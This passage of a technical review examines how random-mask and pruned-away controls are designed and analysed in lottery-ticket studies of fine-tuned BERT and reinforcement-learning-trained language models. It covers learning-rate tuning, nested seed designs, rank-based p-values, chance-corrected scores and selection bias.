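- *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) studies a method in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own answers. A mask of the weights that changed in full training reached 35.1% accuracy in a reasoning model, against 32.9% for a random mask of equal density. Both used the full run's training settings, and equal density does not guarantee that the same learning rate suits both.
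- *GEM* (2025) reports better results from selected weights than from random ones at 0.1% density. Its random masks gave every layer the same number of weights, while its own method favoured some layers. On SST-2, giving every layer an equal number cut that method's accuracy from 89.5% to 85.3%, so a layer-matched control might have closed much of the gap.

The random mask should also stay fixed during training. *SliceFine* (2025) periodically redraws its random masks and finds accuracy similar to that of its structured selections. But ten independent 1% masks together cover about 9.6% of the weights, so a run with a changing mask is a poor control for a fixed 1% ticket.

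The safe rule is to tune the learning rate separately for each mask, with the same range and number of trials for the ticket and the controls. If that takes too much compute, random masks of the same kind and density can probably share a rate tuned on two or three of them. If the best rate is at either end of the range, the search should extend beyond that end.

### Separating the mask from the training run

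Even with a well-chosen learning rate, training one subnetwork twice gives two different scores, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the output layer change between runs. If researchers train five random subnetworks once each, they can't tell how much of the spread in scores comes from the choice of subnetwork and how much from these changes. They can separate the two by training each subnetwork several times, which is called a nested design.

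1. Draw $k$ random masks.
2. Train each mask $r$ times, with a new random seed each time (the number that fixes a computer's chance choices).
3. Average the $r$ scores for each mask.
4. Train the ticket $r$ times too, and average its scores in the same way.

Write the score of run $j$ with mask $i$ as $y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+e_{ij}$, where $\mu$ is the average for all random masks, $a_i$ is the effect of the mask and $e_{ij}$ is training noise. The spread among runs that share a mask gives the noise variance $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$. The variance among the mask averages is then

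$$
\sigma^2_{\text{mask}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{r},
$$

so subtracting $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}/r$ leaves the variance due to the masks.

A design that takes less compute keeps the training seed fixed and changes only the mask, as Adewuyi and colleagues did with their twenty masks. Evidence suggests that fixing the seed removes little of the training noise. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) crosses a set of seeds for the output layer's starting values with a set of seeds for the order of the data. Fixing either one reduced the spread of scores only slightly. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) uses ten seeds of each kind on RTE and finds that fixing one leaves about as much spread as fixing the other.

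In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-weight model trained from scratch had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, varying both would have given about 0.0105. These are rough estimates, with only five models in each group, but they suggest that any small change alters the course of training.

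A new mask is such a change, so training twenty masks with one seed still doesn't separate the effect of the mask from ordinary noise. This does little to weaken Adewuyi and colleagues' conclusion, because nearly all their masks succeeded. It would matter a great deal if someone picked the best of the twenty and claimed it was special.

With a fixed number of runs, it is usually better to test many masks two or three times each than a few masks many times, because repeating the same mask doesn't average out the differences between masks. If the claim is about a pruning method rather than one particular mask, researchers should also repeat the pruning and test several tickets.

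### Ranking the ticket among random draws

A simple test asks how often a random mask would do as well as the ticket. Suppose that the ticket is no better than another random draw. Then each place in a ranking of the ticket and $k$ controls is equally likely to be the ticket's, and its chance of coming first is $1/(k+1)$. If $b$ controls score at least as high as the ticket, the one-sided p-value is

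$$
p=\frac{b+1}{k+1}.
$$

The smallest possible p-value is 0.17 with 5 random masks, 0.05 with 19 and 0.01 with 99. So with five controls, even a ticket that beats them all can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold. In the jet-tagging example from the first section, eight of 200 random sets matched or beat the chosen set, which gives $p=9/201$, or 0.045.

Here is an example with invented scores. A ticket averages 83.1 over three runs, and 19 random masks, also with three runs each, have these averages:

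81.2, 81.5, 81.6, 81.8, 81.9, 82.0, 82.0, 82.1, 82.2, 82.3, 82.3, 82.4, 82.5, 82.6, 82.7, 82.8, 82.9, 83.0, 83.4

One control scores higher than the ticket, so $p=2/20=0.10$. The ticket is 0.8 points above the average control, which is mild evidence of an advantage. If the researchers had drawn only five of these control masks, they would have had a 74% chance of missing the better one and ranking the ticket first.

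The variance of the 19 averages is 0.31. If runs sharing a mask have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, training noise contributes $0.49/3\approx0.16$ to that variance, or about half. Differences between masks account for the rest, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points.

With few draws, a large gap can still be convincing if we assume the scores follow a bell curve. For example, if five controls average 80 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the ticket scores 84, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.001. Ranking the ticket against the controls gives 0.17 because it ignores the size of the gap. Five scores are too few to test the bell-curve assumption, so it is safer to report both p-values.

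The ranking tests only the property that the draws randomise, so the choice between uniform and layer-matched masks matters here too. The test does not suit a pruned-away control made from the lowest-ranked weights, because there is only one such subnetwork. The relevant comparison is then between repeated runs of that subnetwork and repeated runs of the ticket.

### What counts as matching the full model

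Suppose a full model averages 84.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. Prasanna and colleagues count a subnetwork as successful if it reaches 90% of the full model's score, which here is 75.6. Chen and colleagues require a score within one standard deviation of the full model's, which here means at least 83.5. A subnetwork that scores 80 therefore passes the first rule but clearly fails the second.

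The 90% rule ignores noise and how easy the task is. The one-standard-deviation rule is stricter when runs are consistent but more lenient when they are noisy, so subnetworks qualify as tickets more easily in a badly controlled experiment. Both rules can also pass one subnetwork and fail another when their scores are practically equal. With a threshold of 83.5, for example, a ticket at 83.6 passes and a control at 83.4 fails.

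It is better to choose an acceptable loss in points beforehand and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within it. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* uses a two-point margin this way. A report should also give a confidence interval for the difference between the ticket and the control, which neither success rule measures.

Percentages of the full score also give credit for guessing. The chance-corrected score, a more general form of Panigrahi and colleagues' relative gain, removes it:

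$$
\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{full}-\text{floor}} .
$$

The floor is what a model would score without learning the task. If a subnetwork scores 0.62, the full model scores 0.84 and the floor is 0.35, the subnetwork retains $0.62/0.84$, or 74%, of the full model's score. Subtracting the floor from both scores reduces this to $0.27/0.49$, or 55%.

Subtracting the score expected from guessing can change whether a mask counts as a success. In Xu and Zhang's results on RTE, a 0.005% random mask in the smallest OPT model scored 57.9%, against 63.5% for full fine-tuning. The mask reached 91% of the full score, which passes the 90% rule. But guessing between two answers would score 50%, and the mask recovered only 59% of full fine-tuning's gain over that floor.

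On WSC, where the task is to identify what a pronoun refers to, full fine-tuning of that model and LoRA in all three models scored exactly 63.5%. This is almost certainly the score from always giving the more common answer. Any mask that learns nothing will "match" the full model, and the corrected score is undefined because the full model has gained nothing over the floor. Results on such tasks should not count as evidence for a ticket or a control.

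Guessing is sometimes too low a baseline. On IMDB, Rios and colleagues' base Gemma model reached 93.6% with only its output layer trained, 96.3% with a 0.05% random mask and 96.9% with full fine-tuning. The mask's score is 99% of the full fine-tuning score, but it recovers only 82% of the gain over training the output layer alone. Scores that are already zero for guessing, such as CoLA's Matthews correlation, need no correction for chance. Correction never changes how subnetworks rank on a single task, so the p-value stays the same.

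### Choosing and testing on the same data

Pruning finds a ticket by searching through many possible masks, so the ticket's score is partly luck. Suppose researchers test twenty masks on 1,000 examples, and every mask has a true accuracy of 80%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.4 points too high on average. Real masks fail on many of the same examples, which reduces this overestimate, but pruning searches through far more than twenty possibilities.

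Choosing a ticket for its score on a dataset can inflate that score, while a random control's score isn't inflated because nobody chose the control for it. If researchers compare the two on the data that selected the ticket, the ticket can win even when its advantage would disappear on new examples. Researchers can avoid this by training the weights on one set of data, choosing the mask and learning rate on a second, and making the final comparison on a third. When data are scarce, they can choose the ticket on half of the examples, test it on the other half and then swap the halves.

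The number of attempts should match too. If the ticket is the best of five pruning runs, a fair control is the best of five random masks, chosen on the same selection data.

Ilin and colleagues' main tables show how easily this bias can enter a careful study. The team chose learning rates on held-out data, but trained for both one and three passes through the training set and reported whichever scored better on the test problems. In the smaller model, the mask of the smallest weights scored 59.3% after one pass and 43.6% after three, while the random mask scored 54.1% and 52.7%. Taking the better result for each gives the smallest weights a lead of 5.2 points, but averaging the two results puts the random mask ahead, by 53.4% to 51.5%. Readers can check this because Ilin and colleagues label the figures as best observed results and give both schedules in an appendix.

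Prasanna and colleagues used the same examples to choose the ticket in BERT and to score it, which biases the comparison in the ticket's favor. A win for the ticket is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but a tie with a random control is still informative because the control matched the ticket despite the bias.

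## What the controls showed in BERT

The first experiments on controls for fine-tuned language models came from two 2020 studies whose conclusions seem to contradict each other. Prasanna and colleagues claimed in their title that all of BERT's tickets win. Chen and colleagues found that random masks did far worse than tickets, and concluded that the structure of the mask is crucial. Most of the disagreement disappears when you compare their results directly.

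### Tickets, random subnetworks and "bad" subnetworks

Prasanna and colleagues used standard BERT and the nine tasks of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They fine-tuned the model on each task five times, with different starting values for the output layer. They then pruned each fine-tuned model in two ways, once by removing the smallest weights and once by removing whole attention heads and MLP blocks, for as long as it kept 90% of the full model's score. For each surviving subnetwork, or ticket, they built two controls of the same size, one chosen at random and one from the pruned-away parts. If the pruned-away parts were too few to match the ticket's size, they added parts of the ticket. They scored every subnetwork straight after pruning and again after retraining.

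Each cell below shows the score before retraining, then the score after retraining with its standard deviation over five runs. CoLA's score is a correlation, so guessing gives zero.

| Subnetwork | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Always the commonest answer | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Magnitude: ticket | 0.78 → 0.84 ± 0.00 | 0.84 → 0.91 ± 0.00 | 0.85 → 0.92 ± 0.00 | 0.52 → 0.54 ± 0.02 |
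| Magnitude: random | 0.33 → 0.76 ± 0.00 | 0.51 → 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.55 → 0.83 ± 0.01 | 0.02 → 0.16 ± 0.06 |
| Magnitude: pruned-away | 0.32 → 0.62 ± 0.00 | 0.51 → 0.61 ± 0.00 | 0.49 → 0.82 ± 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| Structured: ticket | 0.76 → 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.83 → 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.84 → 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.51 → 0.50 ± 0.04 |
| Structured: random | 0.64 → 0.79 ± 0.08 | 0.69 → 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.69 → 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.43 → 0.42 ± 0.23 |
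| Structured: pruned-away | 0.60 → 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.63 → 0.77 ± 0.12 | 0.62 → 0.86 ± 0.06 | 0.34 → 0.41 ± 0.11 |

The pruning procedure largely determined the tickets' scores before retraining. It stopped when the score was about to fall below 90% of the full model's, a threshold of 0.756 on MNLI. The controls had no such threshold. Removing individual weights at random reduced BERT to chance on MNLI, while removing heads and blocks at random left it with a score of 0.64.

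After retraining, the magnitude-pruned subnetworks rank in the expected order on all eight usable tasks, with the ticket first, the random subnetwork second and the pruned-away one last. The ninth task, WNLI, is a small set of pronoun puzzles on which full BERT scored 0.34, well below the 0.56 from always giving the most common answer. Structured pruning could therefore remove nearly the whole model without lowering the WNLI score.

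With structured pruning, the ranking of the subnetworks largely disappears. On MNLI the three kinds score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.80, and on SST-2 the random one scores highest. But the paper's title overstates the result, because the pruned-away control roughly matched the ticket only on MNLI, SST-2 and RTE, and scored 0.07 to 0.14 lower on the other five tasks.

Calling the structured tickets "winning" also overstates their performance. None of the structured subnetworks, tickets included, came within one standard deviation of the full model's average on any of the eight tasks. In an online essay about the study by Prasanna and colleagues, Rogers says more carefully that structured pruning leaves BERT with no "losing" tickets, even if none of them fully wins.

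### How firm is the tie?

The structured controls varied widely from run to run. Before retraining, the random control's standard deviation was 19 points on MNLI and 13 on SST-2. Retraining reduced it on those large tasks, but it was still 21 points on MRPC, a small test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, and it rose from 11 points to 23 on CoLA. The retrained pruned-away control varied by more than ten points on five tasks. Magnitude-pruned controls hardly varied after retraining.

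Prasanna and colleagues blame a poor match between the subnetwork and the starting values of the output layer. Each ticket was found with one set of starting values, so it suited them, whereas a random subnetwork suited them only by luck. Every run also had its own mask, so the standard deviations reflect both differences between masks and ordinary training noise.

The scores vary so much that equal averages are weak evidence of equally good subnetworks. If the scores follow a bell curve, five runs averaging 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.08 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.69 to 0.89. But four runs at 0.83 and one at 0.65 would give the same average and standard deviation. In that case, random heads and blocks would usually beat the average ticket on MNLI and occasionally do much worse, which is a different finding from "nearly as good". The individual scores would show which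 pattern occurred, but the paper reports only averages and standard deviations.

### What BERT can learn without pre-training

A subnetwork may also score well because the task is easy. To check this, Prasanna and colleagues tested several simpler models and a BERT with random weights, which they pruned at random to the size of the structured pruned-away control.

| Model | MNLI | SST-2 | Average of nine tasks |
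|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Recurrent network with ELMo word vectors | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Untrained BERT, random heads and blocks | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Magnitude-pruned, pruned-away control | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Structured, pruned-away control | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

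(The recurrent networks read each sentence word by word in both directions. They were respectable models before BERT.)

On MNLI, the structured pruned-away control beats the untrained BERT by 17 points, so its heads and blocks must have kept a good deal of the benefit of pre-training. However, more than half of its weights came from the ticket, so the score doesn't show how useful the discarded parts were. The magnitude-pruned version does no better than a model that was never pre-trained. Its score of 0.61 is well above guessing, but a subnetwork can apparently learn that much of MNLI from scratch.

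Untrained BERT is therefore a better baseline for these controls than always guessing the most common answer. On MNLI, the magnitude-pruned random control recovers about 60% of the full model's lead over untrained BERT, which scores 0.63, compared with 84% of the full model's lead over guessing.

Prasanna and colleagues ask whether "bad" subnetworks do well because they contain linguistic knowledge or because GLUE is easy, and they lean towards the second explanation. It fits SST-2, where even the untrained network scores 0.78, but it fits MNLI badly, since an easy task can't account for those 17 points. The knowledge need not be linguistic, though, and they suggest pre-training may help by giving BERT a starting point from which further training goes smoothly.

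The paper's main text gives the magnitude-pruned "bad" subnetwork a CoLA score of 0.24, which needs correcting. The appendix gives 0.02, which fits the average of 0.51. A score of 0.24 would raise the average to 0.53.

### Chen and colleagues: the ticket against a random mask

Chen and colleagues pruned only individual weights, using the iterative procedure to remove 10% of the remaining weights in each round. They covered the GLUE tasks, SQuAD and "MLM", BERT's pre-training task of predicting blanked-out words. The table shows each task at the lowest density where they found a winning ticket. The last two columns show results for the ticket's mask with the pre-trained values either replaced by random ones or shuffled within each layer.

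| Task | Density | Full model | Ticket | Random mask | Random values | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 30% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 70.1 |
| QQP | 10% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| QNLI | 30% | 89.1 | 88.9 | 61.9 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| SST-2 | 40% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| RTE | 40% | 66.2 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 52.7 |
| MRPC | 50% | 85.2 | 84.9 | 69.6 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
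| STS-B | 50% | 88.4 | 88.2 | 21.0 | 9.2 | 19.6 |
| CoLA | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD | 60% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| WNLI | 10% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
| MLM | 30% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 | 14.4 | 42.3 |

The random mask loses 67 points on STS-B, which tests how well a model judges whether two sentences are similar in meaning and is scored by correlation with human ratings. It loses 56 points on SQuAD, 44 on CoLA and 15 on MNLI. The exception is WNLI, where every score, including the full model's, is slightly below what always giving the most common answer would score, so the "ticket" at 10% density is meaningless.

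The ticket also needs its own pre-trained values. With random values in the same positions, it scores about as badly as a random mask, or worse. Shuffled pre-trained values score better than random ones on most tasks, and better than the random mask on MNLI, QQP and MLM.

Only the full model and the ticket have error bars in this table. According to the caption, entries with errors are averages of five runs, so it is unclear how many runs were done for each control. Noise is very unlikely to explain the larger gaps, because magnitude-pruned random controls in the other study varied by no more than six points after retraining. It could more easily explain the ten-point gap on RTE. The control scores for SST-2 are also identical, to the decimal, in a second table at 50% density, which suggests that the team reused one set of runs for both.

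That second table applies the stricter rule that a ticket must equal or beat the full model. A conference reviewer of the paper by Chen and colleagues had objected to calling a subnetwork a winning ticket when it only came close to the full model, and proposed "std dev lottery ticket" as a more honest name. Meeting the stricter rule on SQuAD requires 80% density, and at that density the random mask scores 85.7 instead of 31.8, only 2.5 points behind the ticket. A reader who saw only this table would think that which weights are kept hardly matters for SQuAD.

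### A mask from another task is nearly as good

The transfer experiments of Chen and colleagues add a useful comparison between each ticket and subnetworks that the same method found for other tasks.

At 30% density, transferred subnetworks mostly failed to match the target task's own subnetwork. Subnetworks from only three of the eleven tasks did so on more than two other tasks. The MLM subnetwork transferred best, succeeding on every task. But the failures were often small. If a loss of 2.5 points is allowed, subnetworks from seven of the tasks succeeded on at least half of the others.

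At 50% density, little of the ticket's advantage was specific to its task. On CoLA, which tests grammar, subnetworks from the ten other tasks scored between 0.9 and 5.7 points below the full model. The team also made a mask from BERT's largest pre-trained weights, with no further training before pruning. This pre-trained mask lost 3.1 points on CoLA, where a random mask lost 45, and one point on STS-B, where a random mask lost 67. Task-specific pruning helped more on the small tasks MRPC and RTE, where the pre-trained mask lost nine and seven points.

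The choice of mask matters because a random one fails, but on most tasks a good mask mainly has to keep the weights that pre-training made large. Masks for different fine-tuning tasks had more than 90% of their pruned weights in common. A mask that works almost equally well for grammar, film reviews and paraphrases can't show where BERT stores any one of those skills.

### The two studies agree where they ran the same experiment

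Chen and colleagues describe the rival study as structured pruning, but its published version also covers magnitude pruning, so the two studies can be compared directly. The table below compares their retrained subnetworks at the closest available densities. For the study that did not prune the embeddings, density counts only heads and blocks.

| Task | Density in Prasanna and colleagues | Ticket | Random | Density in Chen and colleagues | Ticket | Random |
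|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 53% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| MRPC | 58% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 60% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| STS-B | 51% | 0.88 | 0.24 | 50% | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| CoLA | 66% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 60% | 0.57 | 0.12 |

Two teams with different pruning schedules got almost the same numbers, including the collapse of random masks on STS-B and CoLA, so the evidence about individual weights does not conflict. "All tickets are winning" refers to heads and MLP blocks, which Chen and colleagues never pruned as units. Random controls do much better under structured pruning, and this needs explaining. The cause could be the choice of pruning unit, the higher density of the structured subnetworks, the components the random controls share with the ticket, or retraining.

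### The pruning unit

Removing a random half of the individual weights damages every sum in the network, whereas removing a random half of the heads leaves the other half intact. BERT also has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. With a mask entry $\nu$ for the block, the result is

$$
\nu\,\mathrm{MLP}(z)+z ,
$$

so when $\nu=0$ the input $z$ simply passes through unchanged. The next layer receives a signal of a familiar kind with one contribution missing.

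With individual weights, a good mask has far more to gain over a random one. Suppose that a matrix's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, and measure a mask by the share of the squared weights it keeps. A random mask of density $s$ keeps a share $s$ on average. Magnitude pruning keeps

$$
s+2t\,\varphi(t),
$$

where $t$ is the cut-off in standard deviations and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point.

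| Density | Random mask keeps | Magnitude pruning keeps | The leftover keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 53% | 94% | 6% |
| 30% | 30% | 78% | 22% |
| 10% | 10% | 44% | 56% |

BERT's weights won't follow the curve exactly, but the pattern at 53%, roughly the density of the MNLI ticket, matches the scores. The ticket loses very little of the signal, the random mask loses about half, and the leftover subnetwork keeps almost none. Heads show no such contrast, since Prasanna and colleagues found that most of them had similarly low importance scores and that removing any of them would have about the same effect.

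A comparison at similar density supports this explanation. In the super-survivor experiment, which used only the heads and blocks that survived pruning in all five runs, the random control for MNLI contained about 31% of the weights in the pool and retrained to 75% accuracy. Chen and colleagues' random mask of individual weights reached 67.5% at 30% density. The comparison is inexact because Chen and colleagues describe pruning all parts of the network, while the super-survivor study left the embeddings intact. But within that study, random masks of individual weights needed a density of 53% to reach 76% accuracy.

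### Density and shared components

The structured random controls were also large. On MNLI they contained about 69% of the ticket's components on average, so the good components among them could have been enough, as Prasanna and colleagues suggested. The super-survivor comparison tests this idea because its controls were much smaller and avoided the ticket's components where possible.

These are the scores after retraining. The last column is the control built from the components least likely to survive.

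| Task | Share of the model's weights | Super-survivors | Random | Least likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 26% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| QQP | 18% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| SST-2 | 13% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| QNLI | 28% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| STS-B | 10% | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| CoLA | 46% | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

In their summary, Prasanna and colleagues say that the controls did nearly as well as the super-survivors on six of the nine tasks. On three of those six, WNLI, RTE and MRPC, the super-survivors scored within three points of what always giving the most common answer would score. They had learned almost nothing, so it is unsurprising that the controls matched them. On the other six tasks, the controls kept up on three and clearly fell behind on three, a much more even result than the summary suggests.

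Shared components can't explain the tied scores on MNLI, QQP and SST-2, because BERT had enough components for three separate sets, and the components that pruning discarded most often did as well as the ones it always kept. This is the best evidence in either study that many parts of BERT can learn the same task.

On STS-B, the random control scored 0.79 when it was large and overlapped with the ticket. A control with only a tenth of the model's weights and no super-survivors scored 0.12, while the super-survivors scored 0.80 at the same size. Small size alone therefore doesn't explain the low score, and the larger control probably depended on components it shared with the ticket. Prasanna and colleagues' explanation seems right for STS-B but wrong for MNLI.

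The CoLA results are harder to interpret. Nine of the twelve MLP blocks were super-survivors, so the controls almost certainly included some of them, yet the controls scored only 0.13 and 0.15. Either the remaining blocks matter a great deal or the controls had a different mix of heads and blocks. The paper does not list which heads and blocks the controls contained.

### Retraining

Before retraining, every kind of ticket beats its controls on MNLI, with the structured ticket ahead by 12 and 16 points. Retraining shrinks the structured ticket's leads to one point and zero, so the claim that all tickets win depends on retraining. The super-survivors, the heads and blocks that every run kept, also needed it. Immediately after pruning, they scored 0.34 on MNLI, no better than guessing.

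Retraining also narrows the gaps under magnitude pruning, from 45 points to 8 for the random control and from 46 to 22 for the pruned-away one. The main scores in both studies come from retrained subnetworks, so retraining alone cannot explain their different conclusions. How much a control recovers with retraining depends on the unit, the density and the task.

The amount of retraining could also matter. Prasanna and colleagues trained the structured pruned-away controls for up to six passes through the data instead of three, and their average score fell from 0.682 to 0.679. They did not report the same test for magnitude-pruned controls, which had more to relearn. Chen and colleagues list one learning rate per task, with no separate search for the random masks. On CoLA, three passes amount to about 800 training steps. If a random mask has badly damaged BERT's language ability, the model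 may need more or larger steps to recover, so some of the 44-point gap on CoLA could reflect slow learning rather than an inability to learn.

### Which heads survive, and what they attend to

If pruning found the parts of BERT that hold a skill, it should find the same parts in every run. Prasanna and colleagues measured agreement between the five runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa for which heads survived ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across tasks. They conclude that the tickets depend more on the starting values of the output layer than on the usefulness of particular pre-trained weights.

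The five runs agreed only weakly on which heads to keep, but more than chance would predict. On MNLI, an average of 95 of the 144 heads survived each run. If each run had chosen its heads independently at random, about 18 would have survived all five, but 40 did. On QNLI, about 10 would have survived by chance, and 31 did. BERT seems to have a modest core of heads that pruning reliably keeps, and many others that are interchangeable.

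Tickets for different tasks shared only slightly more heads than expected by chance. The MNLI and QQP tickets had 54.6 heads in common on average, while two random sets of the same sizes would share 51.6. The MRPC and QNLI tickets shared 57.4, against 52.9 by chance. Magnitude masks over individual weights, by contrast, were almost identical across tasks.

Rogers, in the essay on the work of Prasanna and colleagues, offers two explanations for the structured results. Either most components are redundant, or they differ in ways that the importance scores are too crude to detect. The super-survivors suggest that both are partly right. On MNLI, discarded components did just as well as the super-survivors, which looks like redundancy. On STS-B, a small set chosen by combining five noisy rankings vastly outperformed its controls, so the components do differ and the scores can detect it.

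The team also asked whether surviving heads do anything recognisably linguistic. They used a small image classifier, trained on 400 hand-labelled attention maps, to sort maps of where each head directs its attention into five types. Four are simple patterns, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to punctuation. The fifth, "heterogeneous", covers everything else, and only these heads could plausibly track relations such as the one between a verb and its subject.

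Across heads, the correlation between being a super-survivor and having a heterogeneous pattern was 0.015, or 0.025 after correcting for the size of the signals that each head passes on. These near-zero correlations count against the idea that pruning preserves the heads with linguistic functions, but the test is crude. A heterogeneous pattern shows only that a head might have such a function, and Prasanna and colleagues note that combinations of heads could hold linguistic information that isn't visible in any single head.

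### What neither design separates

Neither paper describes a layer-matched random control. Prasanna and colleagues sampled their random elements from the full model, and Chen and colleagues mention only a random pruning mask. The lack of layer matching probably matters little for magnitude pruning at around 50% density, because the tickets kept a similar share of every part of BERT. At the 10% and 30% densities of Chen and colleagues' QQP and MNLI tickets, some of the advantage could come from how the tickets divide their weights among layers.

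Under structured pruning, depth is a serious alternative explanation for the controls' low scores. The five MLP blocks that always survived on QNLI are in the fifth to ninth layers, so a control built from the blocks least likely to survive has to draw on the outer layers. Its score of 0.57 may mean that QNLI needs those five blocks in particular, or that any subnetwork does badly without blocks in the middle. On STS-B, each subnetwork of super-survivor size had room for about one block, so that block's position could account for much of the gap between 0.80 and 0.13. Testing this by moving one block at a time would take little compute.

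The controls also don't separate the effect of the weights' positions from the effect of their sizes. A magnitude ticket keeps the right connections, if there are such things, but it also keeps large weights, which pass on strong signals. Neither team reports results for a random mask whose surviving weights were scaled up to restore signal strength. If scaling closed most of the gap, the case for particular connections would be much weaker.

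Chen and colleagues had no pruned-away control either, though it would have been easy to build one for QQP, where pruning discarded 90% of the weights. Their random masks show that an average choice of weights does badly at that density, but they don't rule out other good choices besides the ticket.

### A 2026 study without either control

Later studies of BERT-type models have not always made these comparisons. The 2022 studies of trained masks and of "dominant" tickets in RoBERTa both included random masks. Hossain, Samad and colleagues (2026) included neither a random nor a pruned-away control in *BnBERT-iPET*. They adapted a small four-layer model to Bengali and used the lottery ticket procedure to prune it to 10% density, removing a tenth of the network per round. They compared the pruned model with their own unpruned models and with larger models from other teams.

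The pruned model sorted news articles with 88.5% accuracy, against 84.3% for the unpruned version. It identified authors with 97.7% accuracy, about the same as the unpruned version. Hossain and colleagues conclude that pruning removed superfluous weights, and 10% of the weights were evidently enough for these tasks.

It is unclear whether the model needed these particular 10% of its weights. The pruned model was far worse at predicting Bengali text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each word, was 46.9, compared with 1.05 for the unpruned version. Yet it sorted news articles better than before, so the task may not need much from pre-training, and a random 10% of the weights might have done just as well.

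## Testing the claim that reinforcement learning changes a small subnetwork

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes answers to problems in areas such as mathematics or programming, and a program checks each answer. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the answers that passed more likely.

Researchers in this field identify tickets by looking at which weights the training changed, rather than by pruning as with BERT. They then test whether changing only those weights is enough. The other weights keep their earlier values, so even random controls are competitive.

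### A mask taken from a finished run

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. By that measure, 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed, so the paper describes the changed share as roughly 5% to 30%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Reinforcement learning changed weights in nearly all the weight matrices, not just in a few layers.

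(The paper uses "reinforcement learning" broadly. Several of its methods, including one called DPO, learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and need no checking program.)

The team then tested whether the changed weights were enough:

1. Train the whole model and record which weights end up different.
2. Return every weight to its starting value.
3. Repeat the run with the same data, settings and number of steps, but block all changes outside the mask.

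The experiment used DPO and PRIME, a method that rewards correct answers and also scores the steps leading to them. With DPO, the masked run averaged 41.9% over five tests and the full run 40.3%. With PRIME, the masked run solved 72.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the full run solved 69.8%, a difference of twelve problems. A score near 70% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so this is weak evidence that masking helped, but decent evidence that it did little harm.

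The two runs also ended with similar weights. After DPO, 94.0% of the weights agreed to within 0.00001, and after PRIME 90.5% did. In both cases, all of the weights agreed to within 0.0001. Mukherjee's team concludes that training the subnetwork recovers almost the same model, which would go beyond the lottery ticket hypothesis.

Much of that agreement is automatic, because weights outside the mask had the same values before and after the full run, and the masked run never changed them. If these runs left as many weights unchanged as the published DPO and PRIME models did (81.4% and 77.0%), then only about 68% and 59% of the weights inside the masks agreed to within 0.00001.

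The agreement to within 0.0001 is hard to interpret without knowing how many weights the full run moved that far. At the paper's learning rate of 0.0000005, a typical weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far. If hardly any weights did, the model before training would pass the same test.

### Why such a mask is almost bound to work

Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights, $\theta_{\text{full}}$ the weights after the full run and $m$ the mask of changed weights. Apart from changes below the tolerance,

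$$
\theta_{\text{full}}=\theta_0+m\odot(\theta_{\text{full}}-\theta_0).
$$

Grafting the changed weights onto the original model reproduces the fully trained model, so the researchers know before the masked run begins that it can reach a solution as good as the full run's.

The masked run also starts from the same weights and sees the same data. On the first step, each weight inside the mask has the same gradient as in the full run. The runs diverge because some weights outside the mask changed during the full run and later returned to their original values. In a PRIME run, about 8% of all weights did this, while 20% stayed changed and 72% never visibly changed.

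The masked run's success therefore shows that the model could do without those temporary changes. This is evidence that the mask is sufficient, but not that it is better than other masks. Training with a random mask would have been more informative, because a random mask isn't guaranteed to contain a good solution. The 2025 paper reports no such run in its main text or appendices, and uses random masks only to calculate how much overlap to expect by chance.

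*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* made the missing comparison for on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback. It tested a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, and a 3-billion-weight model that also takes images as input on geometry problems.

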